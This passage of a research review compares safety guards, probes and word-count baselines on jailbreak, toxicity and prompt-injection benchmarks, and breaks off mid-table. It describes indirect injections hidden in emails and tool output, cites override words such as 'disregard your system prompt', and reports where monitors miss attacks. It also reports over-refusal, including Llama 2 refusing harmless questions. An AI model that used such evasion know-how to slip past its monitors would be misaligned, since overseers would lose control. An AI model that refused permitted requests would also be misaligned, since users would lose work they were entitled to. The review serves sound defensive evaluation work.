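A word-count baseline uses the same kind of classifier on a list of word counts instead of an embedding. The usual version, TF-IDF, gives the word $t$ in the text $x$ the value

$$\text{count}(t,x)\cdot\log\frac{N}{n_t}$$

where $N$ is the number of training texts and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every text gets a value of zero. If a word occurs in only ten of 1,000 texts, its count is multiplied by 4.6. Many versions also count pairs of adjacent words. Beyond those pairs the classifier has no access to word order, and it starts out treating synonyms as unrelated.

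Even a crude classifier based on word frequencies can be hard to beat. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained TF-IDF classifiers using up to 10,000 words and word pairs as features. These reached an AUROC of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.98 for jailbreaks. Their probe, trained on one Qwen model and transferred to a smaller one without new labels, scored 0.95 for toxicity and 0.93 for jailbreaks.

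The jailbreak result mostly reflects the benchmark, which is part of the ToxicChat dataset. When Lee and Kondor deleted every test text containing any of the baseline's 50 most predictive words, no jailbreaks were left. Even with 25 labelled training examples, the word-count baseline averaged 0.84 on the original test. A high score on this benchmark is therefore very little evidence that a classifier understands jailbreaks.

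Results for a Polish safety classifier are similar. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) trained most of an encoder's layers, as well as the classifier on top, to recognise five kinds of content, including hate, crime and self-harm. They report macro F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall for each category, then averages across the categories. The maximum is 1.

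| Test data | Word-count baseline | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 0.868 | 0.911 |
| Outside benchmark | 0.462 | 0.496 |

The encoder's lead is about four points on familiar data and three on unfamiliar data. The outside benchmark is noisy, though, because 97% of its 520 prompts involve crime and one of the five categories has only four examples in the part used for testing. Scores on familiar data were also a poor guide to design choices. When Górski and colleagues averaged the token vectors instead of using the vector of a marker at the start of the text, macro F1 on familiar data rose slightly, from 0.911 to 0.914. On the outside benchmark, with thresholds tuned on part of it, macro F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.61.

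### Why equal scores don't mean equal cues

If the harmful texts in a test are all full of telltale words, a classifier that responds to danger and one that counts those words will both get them right. Their scores will differ only on dangerous texts that lack the words or harmless texts that contain them.

Lee and Kondor built such a test by choosing harmful and harmless texts with similar vocabulary. These are the AUROC figures for the ordinary and matched tests.

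| Task | Word count: ordinary → matched | Probe: ordinary → matched |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.904 → 0.706 | 0.951 → 0.852 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.982 → 0.828 | 0.934 → 0.778 |
| Content moderation | 0.867 → 0.725 | 0.836 → 0.767 |

On toxicity, the word count lost 20 points and the probe lost 10, so the probe detects something that the word count doesn't, though it probably also uses some of the same words. On jailbreaks, both lost about 15 points and the word count still scored higher. The matching was clearly incomplete, because a word count should score close to 0.5 on texts whose vocabulary doesn't indicate the label. The probe might also have done better on jailbreaks without the move between models.

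Akinrele and Gowda provide the most direct comparison for embeddings from a separate encoder. They trained logistic regression on TF-IDF counts and on embeddings from a small BGE encoder, using the same 694 prompts. On test prompts from the same datasets, AUROC was 0.896 for word counts and 0.933 for embeddings. On harmful and harmless prompts from two unseen datasets, it was 0.673 for word counts and 0.828 for embeddings. Testing only on the familiar datasets would have understated the advantage of embeddings, which was 0.037 there and 0.155 on the unseen ones.

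That is good evidence that the embeddings carried useful information beyond the words. The result is less encouraging for an operator, because at a 1% FPR the embedding classifier caught only 19% of the unseen attacks, compared with 11% for the word-count classifier. The ranking can also reverse. On a different test, whose harmless prompts imitate the vocabulary of attacks, the word-count classifier had the best macro F1 of all the detectors Akinrele and Gowda compared.

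In other tasks, a classifier based on word counts isn't competitive. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that a TF-IDF baseline trained on synthetic data did significantly worse than a probe on the paper's evaluation datasets.

A weak baseline makes the comparison less informative, so it makes sense to try several. Tsatsos tested four baselines on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Single words reached an AUROC of 0.679, while sequences of three to five characters reached 0.728. Prompt length alone scored 0.508, close to chance, so differences in length alone can't explain a high score.

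### Rewriting "make a bomb" as "make a bread"

A more direct approach is to change the harm in a prompt while keeping its phrasing. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *False Sense of Security*, using probes on the last token of a language model's final layer. They trained each probe, a support vector machine, on one dataset of harmful prompts and one of ordinary instructions (Alpaca or Dolly). The probes were at least 98.6% accurate on the original test prompts. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses word counts and treats each word as independent evidence, scored between 84% and 100% across the dataset combinations they tried, mostly above 95%.

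The researchers then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The cleaned prompts are supposed to be harmless, so the correct label for each one is "harmless". Finally, GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts to break up their phrasing. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless half of the data.

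| Model | Harmful dataset | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

Across the datasets, accuracy on cleaned prompts ranged from 8% to 37%. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts, so removing the harm made little difference to the verdict. The probes also raised many false alarms on XSTest, a test set whose harmless prompts contain alarming words.

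These percentages come from a fair stress test, but they don't estimate false alarms in ordinary traffic. GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, and one example in its instructions changed "launder money" to "lauder clothes". Some of the cleaned prompts are therefore strange sentences that few users would write, and they keep nearly all the wording of an attack.

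Wang and colleagues take the recovery after paraphrasing as confirmation that the probes depend on instructional phrasing, and they are probably right. But every paraphrased prompt was harmless, so a probe that classifies anything unfamiliar as harmless would also have scored close to 100%.

Another of their experiments suggests that the probes do lean this way. After training on Alpaca and one harmful dataset, ForbiddenQuestions, probes on seven models caught at most 7.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 15.2% of those in AdvBench. When BeaverTailsEval replaced ForbiddenQuestions, they caught 10.5% to 43.4%. A useful control would be to paraphrase the *harmful* originals in the same way. If the probes still caught those, the recovery would show that they can distinguish harmless from harmful prompts without the familiar phrasing.

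### The representation or the training data?

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. Their results give this some support. On the cleaned prompts, three types of classifier, including a small neural network, all scored between about 23% and 30%. In separate tests on unseen harmful prompts, classifiers did poorly whether they used early, middle or late layers, and whether or not the model had chat training.

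In the cleaned-prompt test, however, the harmless half of the training set was always Alpaca or Dolly, neither of which is a collection of harmless questions written like attacks. The same is true of the toy example, where the classifier fails on "How to" questions even though the embedding marks danger perfectly. Because the test never varied the training data in this respect, it can't show whether a failure comes from a poor representation or a poor training set.

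When they asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of prompts in four datasets, which suggests that the information is available. This doesn't settle the matter either, because the four datasets did not include the cleaned prompts, so nobody knows how the models would have judged "make a bread". A direct question also lets the model do further computation to judge safety, while a probe uses only the vector that the bare prompt produces.

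Tsatsos provides better evidence from probes trained on XSTest, whose 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. Each test held out one type of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterpart, so a probe could not succeed by remembering that contrast. Across four language models, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the best text-only baseline. A linear classifier can evidently detect something about harm in hidden states when alarming words alone don't separate the safe and unsafe prompts in its training set.

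The result held up only partly when Tsatsos applied the same probes to OR-Bench, another collection, written by different people, in which harmless prompts sound harmful.

| Model | XSTest, held-out types | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |
| Best text-only baseline | 0.728 | 0.640 |

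The lead over the text-only baseline shrank from 15–20 points to 3–20 points. Thresholds transferred even less well. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's. The labels may explain some of the loss, since OR-Bench uses automated moderation to decide what counts as toxic, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it. The training set also had only 450 prompts.

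On balance, the training data looks like the larger problem in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Training on a matched set made the probes much better than a word count on one benchmark, which should not happen if hidden states contained only surface patterns. But the probes still did not learn a notion of harm that transferred reliably to another author's prompts.

There is less reason to rely on the representation when the input is an embedding from a separate encoder. The encoder compresses the text without a prompt about harm, and some information may not survive in a form that a linear classifier can use. Opitz and Michail found this with physical measurements, where training a linear model on the embeddings barely helped.

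A builder can check which problem a filter has by labeling half of the cleaned prompts as harmless, adding them to the training set, and testing the retrained filter on cleaned prompts made from a different harmful dataset. If accuracy recovers and the filter still catches the harmful originals, the problem was the old training set. If accuracy doesn't recover, even with many such examples, the builder should suspect the representation.

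### Holding out a whole source

A held-out source test requires several datasets but, unlike rewriting, doesn't require the auditor to already suspect a problem. The auditor trains the classifier on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran this test on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included direct requests for harmful help, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or in the output of software tools. The harmless prompts were mostly ordinary instructions and business emails. The classifier was a logistic regression on a language model's hidden states.

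For comparison, Fomin also used ordinary cross-validation, which divides the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Prompts from every dataset then appear in both training and testing. These are the AUROC figures for the two methods.

| Model | Cross-validation | Held-out source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
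| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With Llama, a random harmless prompt scored higher than a random malicious one 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time on held-out sources. Testing on the official test portions of six datasets would have missed this increase. The AUROC there was 0.997 because the training data included other prompts from the same datasets.

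Part of the fall may come from differences in how the classifiers scale their scores. Fomin calculated the held-out AUROC by pooling scores from many separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.3 need not mean the same thing in each. The best threshold for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. But an operator facing a new kind of traffic wouldn't know the best threshold either, so I wouldn't discount the gap much.

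The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Accuracy on SafeGuard, a collection of prompt injections, was about one percentage point lower when Fomin held it out of training. Accuracy on jayavibhav, another collection, named after its uploader, was 25 points lower. Results also depend on the language model. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a held-out set of attacks hidden in tool output, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

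A held-out dataset can still closely resemble one in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both contain direct requests for harmful help. When Fomin held out one at a time, combined accuracy on the two was 71.1%. When Fomin held out both, it fell to 44.6%.

The source of a text can also be the model that wrote it. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, trained a detector based on word counts on chatbot answers instead of prompts. After training on answers from one small Qwen model, the detector had an AUROC of 0.95 on answers from another Qwen model and 0.52, close to chance, on answers from Google's Gemma.

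### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Six of Fomin's datasets were entirely malicious and five were entirely harmless. For these, a classifier that recognises the dataset automatically knows the label. To see how easy that is, Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using hidden states and 96.6% using the output of a sparse autoencoder, where guessing evenly among 18 datasets would give 5.6%. (A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a hidden state as a very long list of features, nearly all of them zero, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept.)

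One-sided datasets can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. When Fomin repeated the comparison on five datasets with a reasonable mix of malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on held-out sources.

To find the features responsible, Fomin measured how much each feature's weight depends on any single dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

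$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the data and stays near 1.9 whichever dataset is removed, its retention is about 0.95. If removing one particular dataset cuts the weight to 0.1, retention is 0.05. A negative retention means that removing a dataset changes the weight's sign, so the feature counts toward the opposite class.

Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama were shortcuts, and 22 of 50 in Gemma. The count depends heavily on the cutoff. In Llama, it was 7 at a cutoff of 0.3 and 28 at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so checking only where each feature occurs would not have identified them as shortcuts.

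Low retention suggests that a feature is an artefact but doesn't prove it. When Fomin removes the dataset Mosscap, nearly all attempts to extract a password leave the training set, so a feature that detects them should lose its weight. Mosscap accounted for six of the shortcut features, and some of these may be responding to a real attack that only one large dataset contains. Someone still has to look at the texts that activate a feature before deleting it.

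### Seven fixes that did not close the gap

Machine-learning researchers have standard methods for making a classifier ignore where its data came from. Fomin tried seven of them, the first six on Llama and the last on Gemma. The table shows how many points each added to the overall held-out result.

| Fix | Change |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
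| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Give small datasets more weight, but less strongly | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

The second row is the most informative. Removing 16 random directions changed the result by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify a dataset must also help to detect attacks. Removing those directions discards both kinds of information, which raised accuracy on one set of malicious emails by 21 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.

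It is also unclear how much of the gap the shortcut features cause. When Fomin set all 14 of Llama's shortcut features to zero, the average AUROC on datasets with both labels changed by a tenth of a point, apparently because other features carried the same information. Retention can help an auditor notice a problem, but deleting the features identified this way doesn't fix the problem.

### Separating wording from format

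The fall from 0.996 to 0.912 does not isolate the lexical confound, because datasets differ in length, layout, subject and kind of attack as well as in vocabulary. In Fomin's collection, every Mosscap prompt came with the same system message containing a secret password. Each malicious email in the LLMail dataset had a "Subject:" and a "Body:" label. InjecAgent's attacks included machine-readable descriptions of the available tools. A classifier could use any of these features without responding to alarming words.

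These two problems need different fixes. If a filter relies on layout, its builder can put every source into the same template, with the same system message, and retrain it. Changing the template would not help a filter that treats "How to make a…" as a sign of danger. Its training data needs harmless examples with the same phrasing.

An auditor can test for the effects of format and vocabulary separately. The auditor can first rerun cross-validation and the held-out test with all prompts in a common template. If the gap between the two scores narrows, that suggests format contributed to it. The auditor can then run a word-count baseline on the same held-out folds. If its score drops about as much as the embedding classifier's, changes in vocabulary are a plausible cause, though changes in subject would produce a similar drop. Prompts rewritten to keep the phrasing but replace the harmful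 content can distinguish between these two causes.

Exact copies shared between training and test data can inflate cross-validation too, and they call for a separate check.

### How the probes compare with text-only guards

A classifier that does worse on new sources may still be better than the alternatives. Fomin compared the Llama probe, always tested on held-out datasets, with two guard models from Meta that read only text and with Llama-3.1-8B used as a judge. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold to match the alternative's false positive rate on harmless datasets. Each cell gives the share of attacks caught by the alternative, then by the probe.

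| Attack | PromptGuard 2 (0.4% FPR) | Llama Guard 3 (3.0% FPR) | Llama as judge (4.4% FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7%, 45.8% | 97.4%, 63.9% | 85.8%, 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5%, 20.4% | 28.9%, 55.6% | 60.0%, 62.7% |
| Indirect injection | 37.3%, 20.5% | 27.4%, 60.4% | 7.1%, 64.9% |
| Agentic attacks | not possible, 24.3% | not possible, 87.9% | 21.5%, 94.5% |
| Password extraction | 100%, 11.5% | 15.2%, 54.1% | 31.8%, 63.4% |

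Indirect injections are instructions hidden in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email. The agentic attacks hide them in a tool's response. At false positive rates of 3% and 4.4%, the probe caught far more indirect injections than Llama Guard or the judge. It also caught most of the agentic attacks, which neither Meta guard can process because their input format doesn't support tools.

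This is serious evidence against the view that probes only recognise datasets, because the probe was not trained on any examples from the dataset it was tested on. But the result doesn't hold at strict limits. Fomin claims in the introduction that the probe beats all three rivals on indirect attacks, but at a limit of 0.4% it caught 20.5% of them, while PromptGuard 2 caught 37.3%. Llama Guard also remained much better at recognising plain harmful requests, which Meta trained it to do.

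The judge did poorly on indirect injections partly because of its prompt. In a separate test that combined indirect and agentic attacks, Fomin added three worked examples to the prompt, and the judge caught 46.0% of attacks at a 3.5% FPR, up from 11.0% at 1.4% with the original prompt. The probe caught 68.2% in the same test, so it still did better than the judge, but by a smaller margin. All the agentic attacks come from one dataset, InjecAgent, on which the Qwen-3.5-2B probe had failed completely.

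The comparison also doesn't show why the probe did better. The probe had trained on other datasets of indirect attacks, while Fomin used the guards as Meta released them. Its advantage could therefore come from relevant training examples rather than access to hidden states. A text classifier trained on the same folds would help separate these two explanations.

Another possible baseline is the model that the probe is supposed to protect, which may refuse harmful requests by itself. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) concludes that monitors of a model's internal state do no better than the model's own behaviour at the same false alarm rate. An operator should therefore count the attacks that the probe stops and the model would have answered.

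Matching the average FPR can hide large differences between kinds of harmless text. At the probe's default threshold, 6.8% of Fomin's harmless prompts set off a false alarm, but the rate was 0.4% for the everyday instructions in Dolly and 17.4% for business emails from Enron. Indirect attacks often arrive by email, so an assistant that reads its user's inbox would most need the probe to check emails, which is also where the probe raises the most false alarms.

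## Measuring false alarms on harmless text that contains alarming words

On XSTest, the best-known test of harmless text with alarming words, three guards (models that screen text for another model) from 2026 flagged between 4% and 10% of the harmless prompts. These scores can be misleading because a guard that flags nothing gets a perfect score, and a guard retrained on invented examples can pass an invented test while still blocking about a third of similar prompts that people actually wrote.

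Few of the guards in these tests compare stored embeddings. Many are encoders fine-tuned in full to label text as safe or unsafe, and others are language models. The test sets and the way to interpret their results also apply to an embedding filter, but the error rates don't, so its builder has to measure those separately.

### XSTest's paired questions

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions, 25 for each of ten types. The types include homonyms, harmless targets and settings, definitions, history, nonsensical discrimination, and the privacy of public bodies and fictional characters. It also contains 200 harmful questions, made by changing as few words as possible in the harmless ones. Some harmful questions are paired with two harmless ones. A guard that reacts only to the alarming wording treats both questions in a pair the same way, so it gets one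 of them wrong.

The questions were originally used to test chatbots. Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the model reacts to certain words instead of the whole question. Without the standing instructions, outright refusals fell to 14%, so the effect of the same words can depend heavily on the setup.

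Recent guards make fewer mistakes. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability in answer to a developer's yes-or-no question. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports results for a guard called Arbiter, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports results for LR-Guard.

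| Guard | Harmless questions flagged (of 250) | Harmful questions missed (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, threshold 0.50 | 24 (9.6%) | 19 (9.5%) |
| Arbiter | 12 (4.8%) | 6 (3.0%) |
| LR-Guard | 10 (4.0%) | 9 (4.5%) |

The numbers of harmful questions that Arbiter and LR-Guard miss are calculated from their F1 scores, 95.57% and 95.26%. LR-Guard has the lowest false positive rate, 4.0%, but it flags only two fewer harmless questions than Arbiter and misses three more harmful ones. With 250 harmless questions, the 95% interval for LR-Guard's rate is about 2% to 7%, so the XSTest results don't establish which of the two raises fewer false alarms.

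A good score on XSTest is also weaker evidence than a bad one, because the test contains only short English questions and builders have had access to them since 2023. At least one guard discussed below had all 450 in its training data.

### What one threshold does to Jev

Cognetti and Krishnamachari placed Jev in front of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and blocked every prompt with a score of 0.50 or more. The share of 720 harmful prompts that the system answered fell from 73.2% to 2.4%. The share of XSTest's harmless questions that went unanswered rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. ("Answered" means only that the user got a reply that didn't look like a refusal. When one of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's replies to harmful prompts, 34 were harmful.)

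Jev blocked 99.4% of the blunt requests in AdvBench, which supplied 520 of the 720 harmful prompts, but 90.5% of XSTest's harmful questions. The gap widens at stricter limits on false alarms. Raising the threshold to 0.765 cut unanswered harmless questions to 4.0%, but the share of XSTest's harmful questions that got an answer rose from 7.5% to 14.5%. Testing on AdvBench alone would have shown almost no increase in answered harmful prompts.

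Changing the threshold cannot fix every error. Jev gave a score of 0.88 to a question about choking an opponent in judo and 0.47 to one about sniping a local politician. Any threshold high enough to allow the judo question would also allow the sniping question.

Thresholds tuned on so few prompts are also unreliable. The researchers used 60% of the data to choose a threshold that kept refusals of harmless questions within 10%, but it refused 14 of the 100 harmless questions in the other 40%. Chance alone could easily explain the four extra refusals. They also tried letting prompts with middling scores through and having Jev review the answers. With tuned thresholds, this did slightly better than a single threshold on the full data but showed no advantage on the held-out part.

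### How NotInject turns attack vocabulary into a test

Guards against prompt injection react to different words, such as "ignore". Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject from this vocabulary. They counted the words in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then ranked each list from most to least common. For each word $w$, they calculated

$$\Delta r(w)=R_{\text{harmless}}(w)-R_{\text{attack}}(w)$$

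A word ranked 4,000th in harmless prompts and 100th in attacks gets 3,900, which makes it a strong candidate.

The language model GPT-4o-mini removed candidates with no real connection to attacks. Three people with security expertise then rated how often each remaining word appears in attacks, on a scale from 1 to 5, and Li and Liu kept the 113 words that averaged above 3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 with one of these trigger words, 113 with two and 113 with three. The model checked the sentences for hidden attacks, and then people reviewed them.

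The three levels show whether more trigger words cause more false alarms. A guard from ProtectAI flagged 24% of the sentences with one trigger word, 52% with two and 54% with three. The extra trigger words may not explain the whole increase, because 41 of the sentences with three trigger words are technical queries, compared with 16 of those with one.

Newer guards do much better on this test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one alarming word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5% over the same range, while LLaDA-Guard and Google's ShieldGemma flagged none of the sentences.

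A guard with a clean result on NotInject may still raise false alarms often on other text. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guards on other material, found that the ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. NotInject's trigger words come from attempts to override instructions, and a guard trained to detect violence or hate may not react to them. The trigger words in a test have to come from the kind of attack the filter is supposed to catch.

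### Why 50% isn't random guessing here

All four open prompt-injection guards that Li and Liu tested scored below 60% on NotInject, which they describe as close to random guessing at 50%. But every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so accuracy is simply

$$\text{accuracy}=1-\text{FPR}$$

On harmless text alone, a guard that flags half the sentences at random scores 50%, one that flags a random tenth scores 90%, and one that never flags anything scores 100%, though none of them can recognise an attack. A guard that flags harmless texts as often as attacks does no better than chance, so the useful figure is the difference between the two rates.

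| Guard | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fmops | 94.4% | 93.5% | −0.9 |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% | −3.2 |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 99.1% | 97.1% | −2.0 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% | 5.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% | 28.0 |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 53.2% | 40.8 |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 79.1% | 65.8 |

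By this measure, the four open guards at the top really were close to chance, although three scored below 6% on NotInject and the fourth scored 57%. Llama Guard 3 had the best NotInject score but missed nearly three quarters of the attacks.

The attack column averages two test sets, which affects the result for ProtectAI's guard most. It caught 88.5% of the attacks in one set and 8.7% in the other, which consists of indirect injections. On the first set alone, its difference would have been 45 points.

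### Testing a guard one token at a time

Li and Liu built their own guard, InjecGuard, to reduce these false alarms. They first trained an encoder on public collections of attacks and harmless prompts, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A lone token such as "ignore" can't be an attack, so when the guard flags one, it is treating that token alone as evidence of an attack. They had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences containing random combinations of one to three flagged tokens, added about 1,000 of these to the training data, and retrained the guard from scratch.

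False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of attacks caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. Training the existing guard further, instead of training a new one from scratch, only reduced false alarms to 31.9%. The paper's headline gains of 30.8% in average accuracy and 54.17% on NotInject are relative increases over ProtectAI's guard, equal to 19.7 and 30.7 percentage points.

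Adding more sentences reduced false alarms but made the guard miss more attacks. With 500 added sentences, it flagged 25.4% of NotInject and caught 80.6% of attacks. With 2,000, it flagged 7.4% and caught 71.1%. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it had the best average accuracy, apparently on the same test data used for the final results.

The drop in false alarms may also look larger than it is. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training sentences and the NotInject sentences from similar instructions, so the guard could have learned to recognise that style as harmless. There is some evidence that it learned more than the style, because it also let through 91% of the deceptive harmless prompts in PINT, a benchmark from the company Lakera, and let through fewer when trained without the added sentences.

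The token check also works with an embedding classifier. The builder embeds each token, runs the classifier on it, and lists the tokens it flags. A library filter needs a small change, because a single word may score low against long stored attacks regardless of its meaning. One option is to insert each word into the same harmless sentence and record how much the highest cosine similarity rises. A library has no weights to retrain, so the second half of Li and Liu's method doesn't apply directly.

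### Invented sentences and prompts people wrote

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how much it matters who wrote the harmless texts. They invented 600 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts, and selected 872 on similar subjects from three public collections of chatbot prompts. To check the labels, a second person labeled a sample of 200 prompts without seeing the first person's labels. The two agreed on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases.

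One of their detectors, a retrained DeBERTa encoder, had an F1 of 0.988 on an ordinary test. They then added 419 invented harmless prompts to its training data, none of which were in the test.

| Harmless prompts flagged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |

Anyone who tested only on invented prompts would have declared the problem solved. Larger batches of invented examples did not help either.

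Moving the threshold would not have fixed the original detector. In one training run, it gave 32% of the harmless prompts a score of 0.9 or more and 63% a score of 0.1 or less, with few in between. None of the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the collected prompts.

Vocabulary contributes to these errors. A fixed list of suspicious phrases caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 22.9% of the harmless prompts about security. A word-count classifier gave high weights to words such as "disregard" and "instructions", and such terms appeared in 22.7% of the collected prompts. The classifier assigned a 0.72 probability of attack to a user's question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky.

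DeBERTa's flag rate also varied with phrasing. It flagged 59.1% of the collected prompts that assigned the chatbot a role, set up a fictional scene or told the chatbot to run something, and 24.7% of the others. A test made only of harmless statements with trigger words would miss this difference, so it should also include harmless instructions. The rate also varied by source, from 4.7% in one public collection to 37.0% in another.

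Operators can find such texts by searching their own logs for the words that their filter reacts to. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a similar search of the code-sharing site GitHub for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. After automatic filtering, 123 posts from one month remained, and 116 of them were false positives, the kind of harmless text that a test needs. Of these, 53 were ordinary English such as "return exactly", 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted attacks, and 12 were tests of detectors and similar tools.

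The resulting false positive rate applies only to harmless text that contains alarming words, so its effect on the overall rate depends on how common such text is. A filter that flags 31% of these texts adds about 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate if they make up 2% of harmless traffic, and about 6 points if they make up 20%, as they might on a forum for security researchers. Even if a filter flags none of 339 independent texts of this kind, its true false positive rate on such text could still be as high as about 0.9%.

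### One guard in six applications

In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) placed trigger words from NotInject in harmless requests to six kinds of assistant. They also hid attacks in requests to the same assistants, using wording meant to avoid common trigger words. GPT-4o generated most of the material. Two of the guards had nearly opposite results.

| Assistant | ProtectAI: harmless flagged | ProtectAI: attacks missed | Deepset: harmless flagged | Deepset: attacks missed |
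|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 27.1% | 30.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Films | 43.3% | 22.8% | 70.8% | 0.5% |
| Covid | 43.3% | 29.2% | 79.8% | 0.5% |
| Stocks | 48.8% | 23.9% | 83.1% | 0.5% |
| Shopping | 61.3% | 24.0% | 62.2% | 1.4% |
| Travel | 82.3% | 15.0% | 16.9% | 0.8% |

ProtectAI's guard raised the fewest false alarms on Python questions and the most on travel, while Deepset's did the reverse. The operator of a travel assistant could not have used a general benchmark to choose between them.

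The results for two other guards seem to come from a mistake in the experiment. In five of the six applications, InjecGuard flagged at least 98% of harmless prompts and missed at least 98% of attacks. Reversing its verdicts would make it nearly perfect, which suggests that someone swapped its output labels. Swapped labels would also explain why Fmops flagged no prompts, harmless or harmful, although it had flagged over 90% of both in Li and Liu's test.

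Kholkar and Ahuja then trained their own guard, CaptureGuard, in separate versions for Python, films and stocks. On new prompts from the generator that produced its training data, it flagged at most 2.1% of harmless prompts and missed at most 0.15% of attacks. On NotInject, it flagged 21%, compared with 12.7% for InjecGuard. Shire and Kim's detector also got its near-perfect result on test prompts made in the same way as its training data.

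### The cost in missed attacks

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, compared commercial guards, trained classifiers and language models on both kinds of error. They report F1 scores, which understate the errors on a test set where every text has the same label. If a guard classifies a share $r$ of such a set correctly, then

$$F_1=\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

An F1 of 0.92 on harmless prompts therefore means a false positive rate of about 15%, not 8%. The percentages below use this conversion and assume that all prompts in a set have the same label.

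A guard can look excellent on harmless prompts alone or on attacks alone and still do badly on the other. Microsoft's Azure guard flagged none of the prompts in PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but caught only about 0.5% of the attacks in a set called SAGE. Amazon's Bedrock guard caught about 99% of a set of advanced jailbreaks but flagged about 94% of a popular collection of harmless prompts, many of which ask a chatbot to play a role.

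Differences between products could have many causes, so changing the instructions of a single model gives the clearest evidence of a trade-off. Kumar and colleagues gave four language models a short moderation policy, then a detailed one.

| Model | PHTest prompts flagged: short → detailed | SAGE attacks caught: short → detailed |
|---|---|---|
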